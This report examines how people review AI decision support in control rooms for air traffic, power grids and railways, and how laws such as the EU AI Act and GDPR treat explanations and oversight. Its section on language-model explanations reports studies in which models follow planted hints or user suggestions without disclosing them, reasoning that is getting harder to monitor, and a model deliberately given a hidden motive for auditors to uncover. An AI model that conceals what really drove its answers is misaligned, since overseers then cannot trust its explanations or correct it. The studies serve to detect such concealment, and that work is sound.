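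Controllers found Falcon harder to interpret, partly because it showed its plans for so many aircraft. They also trusted an agent less when it repeated a mistake, and even a safe and transparent agent could fail to earn their trust if its controlling fell below their professional standards.

These sessions provide better evidence of diagnosis than a preference survey, because the controllers identified specific faults. But the researchers do not report how many faults the controllers missed, and the study had no comparison group without the displays. The controllers were also only observing, so they had more time to think than they would have had while directing traffic.

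NATS could run a more systematic test. Carvell and colleagues adapted its course for trainee controllers so that instructors can assess AI agents by the same standards as trainees. An agent controls three simulated half-hour exercises, and instructors grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. To check that grading is consistent, at least seven instructors independently assessed each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by AI agents. Researchers could show controllers graded recordings, with and without explanations, and count how many of the known faults the controllers found.

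### How review changes between the day before and real time

Grid operators can review a plan for tomorrow at leisure, but they know less about tomorrow's conditions than about the present. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed this trade-off in two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning as they worked. Uncertainty falls as the moment of action approaches, while time pressure rises. The researchers designed a different form of review for each stage:

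| | Day ahead | Same day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Medium | High |
| What the AI helps to produce | Plans for several different forecasts | A set of plans to use in stages | One plan to use immediately |
| What the operator mainly judges | Which forecasts matter and what they have in common | How to balance cost, risk and complexity | Whether a plan removes the overload |

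A day ahead, an operator might see four weather forecasts that imply congestion in different places. The operator picks two, asks for plans for each, and has the tool test each plan against the other forecast. If one plan works under both, the operator can keep it ready and wait. The operator has time to read an explanation at this stage, and the most useful one would show which assumptions the plan depends on.

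On the day itself, the operator might notice that most of the good plans connect one substation in the same way. The operator can lock in that arrangement, ask the tool to improve the rest, and repeat this until the plan covers the likely conditions. The tool then keeps checking the plan against new forecasts and raises an alert if the plan no longer works. The operator therefore does not have to review the whole plan every hour, but depends on the alert to know when to review it again.

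In real-time operation, after a line fails, the operator needs to know whether the grid can survive another failure. They first check the plans prepared for this event. They then limit the search, for example to one region and less than five minutes of computing, and choose from the results.

The operator therefore does much of the real-time review before the tool produces its answer, by studying plans for such failures in advance and restricting what the tool may propose. This saves time, but a badly chosen restriction could exclude the best plan. Koster and colleagues present these patterns as designs and did not test whether they help operators catch errors.

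Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving controllers advice before they have decided what to do, presumably because they are less willing to accept it afterwards. Cognitive forcing reverses this order by having people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Advising first suits a system whose advice is nearly always better than the controller's judgement, but an independent judgement is more valuable if the controller's job is to catch the system's mistakes.

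### Railways and the AI4REALNET framework

AI4REALNET is a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control whose partners include TenneT and the German and Swiss railways. It distinguishes three ways to divide work between people and AI. Under full human control, the AI gathers information and may suggest actions, but a person decides and acts. In joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each make decisions and must keep the other informed. Under full AI control, the person gives the system tasks and steps in only if something fails. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* places GridOptions under full human control and says it should prove reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT considers the other two arrangements.

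When a breakdown or a late train disrupts the timetable, railway dispatchers can change a train's speed, route or platform. If a freight train breaks down outside a busy station, for example, holding a local train for three minutes might let an express pass, but the local train could then miss its platform and delay two others. Mussi and colleagues write that dispatchers must decide within minutes in an emergency but may have up to a few hours for a temporary obstruction. Swiss Federal Railways already has software that monitors traffic and offers alternative routes.

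The project describes two ways to use AI for this job. In the joint version, the AI can propose a new schedule for the dispatcher to check, or check one that the dispatcher proposes. Having the dispatcher propose the schedule keeps them in practice and ensures that somebody has thought about the problem independently, but it is slower if the AI could have found a good schedule immediately.

In the highly automated version, the AI detects the problem and changes the schedule itself. Supervisors review its overall performance and adjust settings such as how much priority express trains get or how long a delay must be before the system acts. Giving express trains more priority is closer to revising the model than to overriding it, which is what a dispatcher does by rejecting a schedule in the joint version. Supervisors therefore mainly need to know how the system generally behaves, such as which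 trains it tends to delay.

Full AI control makes it hardest for a person to step in. The framework requires the system to return detailed control to the operator when a fault occurs, so the operator would take over at the most difficult moment, perhaps after months of doing little of the work. The controllers in ARTIMATION feared a milder version of this. Having practiced regularly without the AI would probably help the operator more than an explanation on the screen.

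*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project's work up to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators. The project has protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, simulators for all three kinds of network, and software that imitates equipment failures and cyberattacks. Evaluators could use that software to make the AI's advice wrong while an operator is reviewing it, then count how many errors the operator catches, which the GridOptions evaluation could not measure.

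## Explanations written by language models

An operator can ask a language model about an alarm, get an answer in sentences, and ask a follow-up question, which makes this the easiest kind of explanation to use. But one sentence can mix several kinds of claim, and a reviewer has to check each kind differently.

Suppose a model writes, "Dissolved gas has doubled since March, which suggests an internal fault, so I rated this transformer high-risk." An engineer can look up the gas readings, and she knows from experience whether such a rise suggests a fault. She can't tell from either whether the gas led the model to its rating, but after confirming the first two claims she may easily assume that it did. The model's actual reason may not matter if she only has to decide about this transformer, but it does if she wants to know whether to trust the next rating or what to repair in the model.

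### Text before the answer, text after it, and text about another model

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. A model computes each word fragment from all the text before it, so its reasoning becomes part of the input to its answer and can change it. A reviewer can see from the reasoning what the model considered, such as whether it looked at a power transformer's load. But the answer is also computed from the original question, and something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites experiments in which models still reached correct answers after researchers had cut short or corrupted their reasoning. In other experiments it cites, models settled on an answer early and went on writing reasoning that made no difference.

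A justification that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced the answer, so it is weak evidence of how the model reached it. It may still contain a good argument, which the reviewer can test like any other. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models guessed which answers a teenager had written and explained themselves after learning the truth. The model whose guesses depended most on the stereotype also used some form of the word "stereotype" far more often than the others, in 68 of its 114 explanations.

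*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments on whether models can observe their own workings. Researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection.

A language model can also put another model's attributions into words. In the transformer example, where SHAP assigns 16 points to gas and 12 to temperature, the language model might write "mainly gas, then heat". The engineer can compare that sentence with the scores. However, any fault in the scores carries over to the sentence, and the language model may add a cause that isn't in the scores, such as a failing fan.

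### Planting a hint

To test whether a model states its true reasons, researchers can supply one of the reasons themselves. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly on its own.
2. Add a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Count the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Among those cases, count the share in which the reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

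If 100 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of them, the score is 40%. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could follow cues in a prompt without mentioning them in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that reasoning models acknowledged some kinds of hints as little as 25% of the time.

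Young's study, from March 2026, compares the reasoning with the answer that the user sees. It covers 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the hinted wrong answer:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

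In more than half of these cases, a user who read only the answer would have missed a hint that appeared in the reasoning. The share ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another, so a utility cannot assume that its assistant behaves like the average. The utility should ask the vendor whether operators and auditors can see the reasoning.

How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When it was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both places in 58.8% of cases and in neither in only 2.4%. *Lie to Me* (2026) also describes a hint that added no text, in which the choices were reordered so that the target answer always came first. Models mentioned this hint nowhere in about 38% of cases, although there were only 186 cases. Influences in real use often add no text either. An assistant might favour whichever switching plan comes first in its list, and nothing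 in the text would alert the operator.

Young's figures probably overstate how often the reasoning reveals a hint's influence. Young counted a hint as mentioned if certain words appeared, such as "professor" or "expert", so "the professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" would count even though it denies the influence. Young also included every incorrect answer that matched the hint, even if the model would have made the same mistake without it. The first step in the *CRoS* procedure largely avoids this problem.

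*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also tests disclosure, but by planting text in the model's reasoning. The planted text might be an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer, with either a mild or an outrageous reason. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation gives the real reason for the omission.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

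### When the assistant agrees with the engineer

When an engineer types "I think this is a faulty thermometer. Do you agree?", the assistant may agree only because she suggested it, in which case she has learned nothing. Its agreement is a second opinion only if it would have blamed the thermometer anyway, and she can't tell from the answer whether it would have.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell users which of the two has happened. They gave eleven leading models questions accompanied by a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any information the answer relied on, or "none". They also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four tries without it.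 They counted it as not influential if the model didn't follow the suggestion, or gave the same answer at least three times without it. They left out the cases in between.

Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. The other two named suggestions more freely, including many that had made no difference:

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
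|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of other suggestions that it did not name. Guessing gives 50%, and no model scored above 66%. Earlier hint tests would have rated GPT-5 mini highly because they count only the influential hints that a model fails to mention. But a model that credits a reviewer's suggestions nearly every time is hardly more useful to her than one that never does.

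Zhou and colleagues also trained an open model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 74% in the reasoning but 50% in the final answer, so the training didn't carry over to the part that users read. They got better results by taking each model's own responses, correcting only the last line to match what the repeated questions had shown, and training the model on the corrected responses. Four open models trained this way scored between 85% and 90%.

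The trained models still sometimes confused agreement with dependence. In a wider test, one of them was wrong in 339 of 2,121 responses, about one in six. Training only on users' suggestions also made attribution worse for other information, such as a tool's output or a retrieved document. A control-room assistant would use all of these, so a vendor would need to train and test it on each.

The engineer can run the researchers' test herself by starting a new conversation, leaving out her theory and asking the same question a few times. If the assistant keeps blaming the thermometer, her suggestion wasn't the cause of that answer. The test takes a minute and does not depend on the assistant's explanation of its own reasoning.

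### Translating internal activity into text

Between reading a question and writing an answer, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to read these because they may reflect things the model never writes down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning activations into sentences with three copies of the same model. The first is the model under study. The second receives one of its activations and writes a description. The third receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

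A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain information about the activation, but it may still be false as a human reader would understand it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. But they found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation.

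Anthropic tested the method on a Claude model that it had given a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who could read the descriptions identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, even without access to the data used to implant it. Auditors with other tools succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but cannot use the text to check whether the model had a thought that the description attributes to it. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation it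 describes.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such tools help people predict what a model will do. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Anthropic's method, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. They began with odd behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to describe a short program that picks random numbers. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model, which made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

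The researchers collected many experiments like this one. They showed another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Descriptions of the activations didn't improve its predictions over the conversation alone, and neither did two other tools for reading activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the transformer example, such a description might mention both high gas and high risk without showing whether the gas led to the risk rating.

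These results are compatible. A list of themes, even an unreliable one, can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. A reviewer who already suspects a particular cause needs to know whether it mattered, and changing the input is a better way to find out.

Lindsey's December 2026 update describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's activations into text now feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A utility that runs an open model could try the method, since Anthropic has released code and trained versions for several such models, but one that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its activations.

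### Correcting misreadings in conversation

Even a faithful explanation can mislead a reader who infers more from it than it shows. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the prediction would change if one input varied.

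All nine correctly read what each explanation showed. But when the researchers asked about something an explanation didn't show, they rarely noticed it was missing, and they made up a rule to get an answer. Four assumed that an input with a negative score should be increased, the kind of inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unsafe. Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine judged importance from the slope or shape of the curves.

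Showing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, although together they contained all the answers. People kept to the explanation they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that retrieved the right explanation for each question didn't reliably help either, because it never told them why the first explanation couldn't answer the question.

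Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first compares the user's question with a written description of what the current explanation can support. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says so, explains why, and shows one that can. Conventional software computes all the values, and the language model only interprets questions and words the replies. For example, an engineer looking at the SHAP scores for a transformer might ask whether cooling the oil would lower its risk. The chatbot would reply that the scores cannot show this, then rerun the risk model with the oil temperature set to normal and report the new risk.

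In an online experiment, 316 people studied one type of explanation for two applicants, some of them with a chatbot. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants without it. For six of the questions, the correct response was that the explanation could not provide the answer. The table gives the share of those six that people recognised:

| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot states the limit | Chatbot also shows a suitable explanation |
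|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve for one input | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People with the full chatbot also did better on the other four questions, rising from 67.6% to 80.4% with SHAP scores. Choosing "cannot tell" more often would have lowered their results on those questions, so that habit alone does not seem to explain their improvement.

The participants were mostly unfamiliar with AI and were tested right after the training. The experiment shows that they read explanations better, but not that they would catch more errors, because nobody had to decide whether the model was wrong. Engineers may start with fewer misconceptions, although Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which data scientists also misread explanations. A utility could use such a chatbot in training at little risk, because a misunderstanding there wouldn't shut off any equipment.

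### Assistants for control rooms and industrial decisions

*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) describes eGridGPT, an assistant from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies for grid operators. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid where it can test actions. Kroposki lists three uses: reducing the number of separate displays, automating studies of planned outages (1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes), and interpreting alarm floods, which can reach 1,000 alarms an hour.

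A related alarm tool would guide the operator through an event. In Kroposki's example, many substation lines are down and measurements have stopped arriving. The tool offers yes-or-no choices to restart the communication link, rerun the power-flow calculation and change the output of power stations. It then warns that an energy emergency may be coming, gives the reason and points to the procedure that applies.

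An operator can check most of the assistant's explanation. The alarm log shows whether the measurements stopped, and the simulation calculates the effect of a proposed action from a model of the grid, whatever reasons the language model gives. Omissions are harder to catch, because at 1,000 alarms an hour nobody can compare the summary with the whole log. If the assistant omits the one alarm that matters, its explanation will still read well, and the operator will simulate the wrong problem. Participants in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment had a similar problem when the highlighting they relied on failed. A simple rule that always displays certain alarms, whatever the assistant writes, would give some protection.

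Kroposki presents eGridGPT's design and intended uses but no test results, and asks how anyone can validate the AI's performance and make sure it is trustworthy. According to the slides, North American security rules currently allow no cloud service for this work, so the laboratory wants eGridGPT to run on a utility's own computers, even on a laptop. That rules out the strongest models that companies offer only over the internet, so published results for those models are a poor guide to how eGridGPT would perform.

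Mitsubishi Electric has announced AI agents that debate industrial decisions with one another. A debate could show a reviewer the objections to a decision, which a single justification lacks. If one agent argues for postponing a repair and another argues against it, the engineer can see which facts they dispute and check those first. This is close to Evaluative AI. But agents that share a model or a data source may share a mistake that none of them will raise. A buyer could test this by feeding the agents a false sensor reading and counting how often at least one agent questions it, then how often the engineer does.

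### When the system is more capable than its reviewer

Review usually rests on the assumption that the expert knows better than the AI, or could work out the answer with more time. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, including several that were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

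When an AI system is more accurate than the expert reviewing it, the expert's disagreement is weak evidence that the system has made a mistake. Suppose the system is right on 98% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the expert on 90%, with independent errors. They disagree on 116. The AI is right in 98 of those cases and the expert in 18, so an expert who overrides at every disagreement corrects 18 errors and introduces 98. In another two cases both are wrong, and because they agree, nobody notices. The expert should treat a disagreement as a reason to check the decision, and should override it only if the check supports doing so.

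An engineer can still check some plans even if she could not have found them herself, because a solution is often easier to verify than to find. A grid with 30 busbar couplers, each open or closed, has more than a billion possible arrangements. Testing one proposed arrangement against the failure of any one of 500 lines and transformers takes 501 power-flow calculations, including one with everything working. At a tenth of a second each, the calculations take less than a minute.

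A language model's written reasoning can help an expert check its answer even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer. A physicist can check a derivation line by line, and a valid derivation proves its result however the model reached it. A person may be unable to follow a long derivation, though software can check some kinds of proof. No derivation can prove a forecast that a power transformer will fail within a month, but an engineer can inspect the transformer or look at how earlier forecasts turned out.

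Experts can also check a decision without being better than the system at the calculation. They may know facts that are missing from the system's data, such as that a crew is working at the substation or that a town's hospital is running on its backup supply. They can also check whether the system is pursuing the right goal, for instance whether its decision saves money by taking a risk that the utility would refuse.

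It is much harder for an expert to confirm that the system has overlooked nothing or that no better plan exists. If she must decide in three minutes, with no independent test or relevant knowledge of her own, she is relying on the system's past record, even if she has read a persuasive explanation. The utility's log should show this so that nobody later counts her approval as an independent check.

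## What laws and regulators require

Laws on AI decisions impose three duties that people often confuse. A vendor may have to tell the organisation using its system how the system works and where it fails. Both the vendor and the organisation may have to enable human oversight by making sure somebody can overrule or stop the system. The organisation may also have to explain a decision to the person it affects.

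The duties to document an AI system, to let staff override it and to explain its decisions to the people affected are separate, and meeting one does not meet the others. A bank can send a refused applicant a clear list of reasons even if no loan officer could have changed the decision. A grid company can have a detailed manual and a stop button for its AI system and still owe no explanation to the households it disconnects. This is roughly the position under European Union law, which has some of the most detailed rules on the subject.

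### Which infrastructure systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's introduction, explains that if these systems failed, they could endanger life and health on a large scale. Point 5 covers systems that decide on public benefits, assess credit, price life and health insurance, or prioritise emergency calls.

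Neither point covers railways or aviation. AI in those sectors can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for purposes such as optimisation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The vendor's description matters because the vendor determines the system's intended purpose, but a pump controller described as an efficiency tool still qualifies if a malfunction could contaminate drinking water.

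In May 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on where the line falls. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Warning a grid control centre of likely outages so that operators can take precautions |
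| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Sensing pressure in a water supply | Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a digital network |

The two grid examples are hard to tell apart, since both systems detect anomalies and leave the decision to an operator. The Commission argues for excluding the warning system because a false warning does not create an outage, but this argument does not cover missed warnings. Operators who have come to rely on the system could overlook a real problem when it fails to warn them, as people did in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment when the highlighting failed.

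The draft could be read as either including or excluding the transformer model. It excludes several predictive maintenance tools because other safeguards would still work without them. But McCann FitzGerald reports that the draft also counts detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting them could directly compromise the infrastructure. A tool like GridOptions, which only recommends plans, looks closer to the excluded examples.

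The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also limit point 2 to organisations that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

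### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives these dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting the AI literacy of staff who use AI | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Information and oversight for Annex III systems, including infrastructure and credit | 2 December 2027 |
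| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, on explaining decisions to the people affected, formally took effect on 2 August 2026 because the EU did not postpone the chapter it is in. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. If a refused borrower invoked Article 86 today, the lender would have a strong argument that no system qualifies yet.

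Outside the public sector, systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a vendor sells one copy of an alarm tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028, but some infrastructure may run on exempt systems long after that.

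The exemption could also discourage repairs. A utility that finds a fault in an old model may hesitate to ask for a redesign if that would make the model subject to the whole Act. A small correction, such as flattening one curve in an additive model, would probably not count as a significant change, but the amendments give no precise threshold.

### Information for the organisation that uses the system

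The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions to the buyer must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, the oversight measures, and any foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For the transformer model, the instructions should warn that predictions are less reliable in a heatwave if the vendor knows or could foresee this.

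The part about explanation is weaker, because the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". A vendor of a black-box model could argue that its system has no such ability, so there is nothing to describe. The buyer could reply that the Act still requires that buyers be able to interpret the output, and that they can't if the system lacks this ability. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much transparency is enough.

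Article 13 also sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful. If a vendor supplied saliency maps that barely change when researchers randomise the model, a buyer who wanted to object would have to rely on the general requirement for correct information. The article also does not expressly give the buyer the right to run the model on altered inputs, which is often a better check than any explanation. A utility that wants this access should put it in the contract.

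### The power to interpret, override and stop

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the vendor must supply a high-risk system in such a way that these people can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools
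- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it in a safe state.

Explanation methods mainly serve the third of these abilities. The Act mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account, so a vendor may be able to comply another way, such as by showing the raw readings beside the output.

Stopping an infrastructure system safely can require more than a stop button. If an AI system balances a power grid and an operator turns it off, something else must take over immediately, or the shutdown could cause a blackout. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the safe state is and test the handover.

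Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish a supervisor, who can interrupt a system that acts by itself, from a gatekeeper, who must approve an action before the system can take it. They read the Act as permitting even fully automated operation, as long as people can oversee the system. They also point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification that treats human control as something engineers can verify, including whether control passes to a person in time. This makes it more useful to engineers than the Act's general wording.

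Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time, although nobody can oversee a system without enough of it. A regulator could infer a time requirement from Article 14, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A regulator could also use that word to justify requiring tests of whether reviewers catch errors, since the earlier experiments show that they often do not. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

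### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The European Commission's *Article 86* text gives a person the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except those under point 2, which is critical infrastructure.

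The exclusion makes some sense when an AI system reconfigures a substation, because this affects thousands of people slightly and involves no decision about any of them. But if a safety system chooses which streets lose power in a shortage, a resident who depends on a ventilator at home is affected as seriously as anyone refused a loan, yet has no right to an explanation under Article 86. Someone given low priority by an ambulance service could have that right, because emergency dispatch comes under point 5. The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on deployers* shows a similar gap in Article 27, which requires some organisations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights but leaves out critical infrastructure.

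The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a separate law that has applied since 2018, already gives some people a right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

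Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR. The two laws therefore divide the work according to how much a person contributes to the decision. Take the credit model that gives an applicant a 12% chance of default:

- If software refuses everyone above 10%, the GDPR applies.
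- If a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence and then refuses, Article 86 would apply instead.
- If the officer nominally decides but always follows the score, the GDPR probably still applies.

The last case follows from a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. European data protection authorities also say that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a company can't avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having someone merely approve the system's output.

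How much an explanation under Article 86 must contain is still open. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that it must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The text of Article 86 requires an account of the system's role, which could be as little as "the score was one of three factors". French law is more specific for decisions by public bodies. On request, they must disclose how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used, and its parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's case. This duty also applies when software only supports a human decision.

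### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information" (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce that decision. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

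The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so it is not enough to hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

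That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. CK might have been told, "with two more years at your current address, you would have passed". The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation, so a plausible explanation based on income would not be enough if the score depended on the address. However, the Court did not rule on particular methods. A single counterfactual can leave out most of what influenced a score and may not always be sufficient.

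The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. National law cannot pre-empt that decision by generally excluding access to trade secrets, as an Austrian provision did.

This ruling doesn't directly help an engineer reviewing a vendor's model for power transformers, because only people have data protection rights. But the same arrangement would work in a contract. The vendor could show its model to an independent assessor, who would test it and report to the utility without revealing the formula.

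### Aviation, North American grids, US agencies and Japan

Rules outside the AI Act and the GDPR put different weight on the three duties:

| Rules | Inform the organisation | Enable oversight | Explain to the person affected | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation guidance | Yes | Yes | No | Guidance, with formal rules proposed |
| North American grid standards | No AI-specific duty | Indirectly | No | Binding |
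| US federal policy on high-impact AI | Partly | Yes | Appeal, but no separate duty to explain | Binds federal agencies |
| US credit law | No | No | Yes | Binding |
| Japan's AI guidelines | Yes | Yes | Where reasonable | Voluntary |

The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, has developed its own guidance. Cocchioni and colleagues describe how EASA separated development explainability, which concerns the algorithm, from operational explainability, which concerns front-line staff. An engineer certifying a conflict-detection model and a controller using it therefore get different explanations.

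Under the 2024 version of EASA's guidance, developers should work out what explanation each output needs and time it according to how urgent the situation is. Timing explanations this way fits the results from ARTIMATION, where experienced controllers preferred a plain display under time pressure. The guidance is also more precise than Article 14 of the EU AI Act about when an explanation is useful. Users should be able to request more detail and see how reliable an output is, and the system should record enough data for investigators to explain its behaviour afterwards. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that would formally include its approach in aviation rules.

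NERC, which sets binding reliability standards for North American grids, requires utilities to staff real-time control positions with certified operators. Transmission operators must also act to keep their part of the grid reliable. These standards make the utility responsible whether an engineer or an AI tool produced its plan, but they do not specify what the tool must explain. Guidance that deals with AI directly is voluntary, such as the joint principles from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which Canada's cyber security agency also signed.

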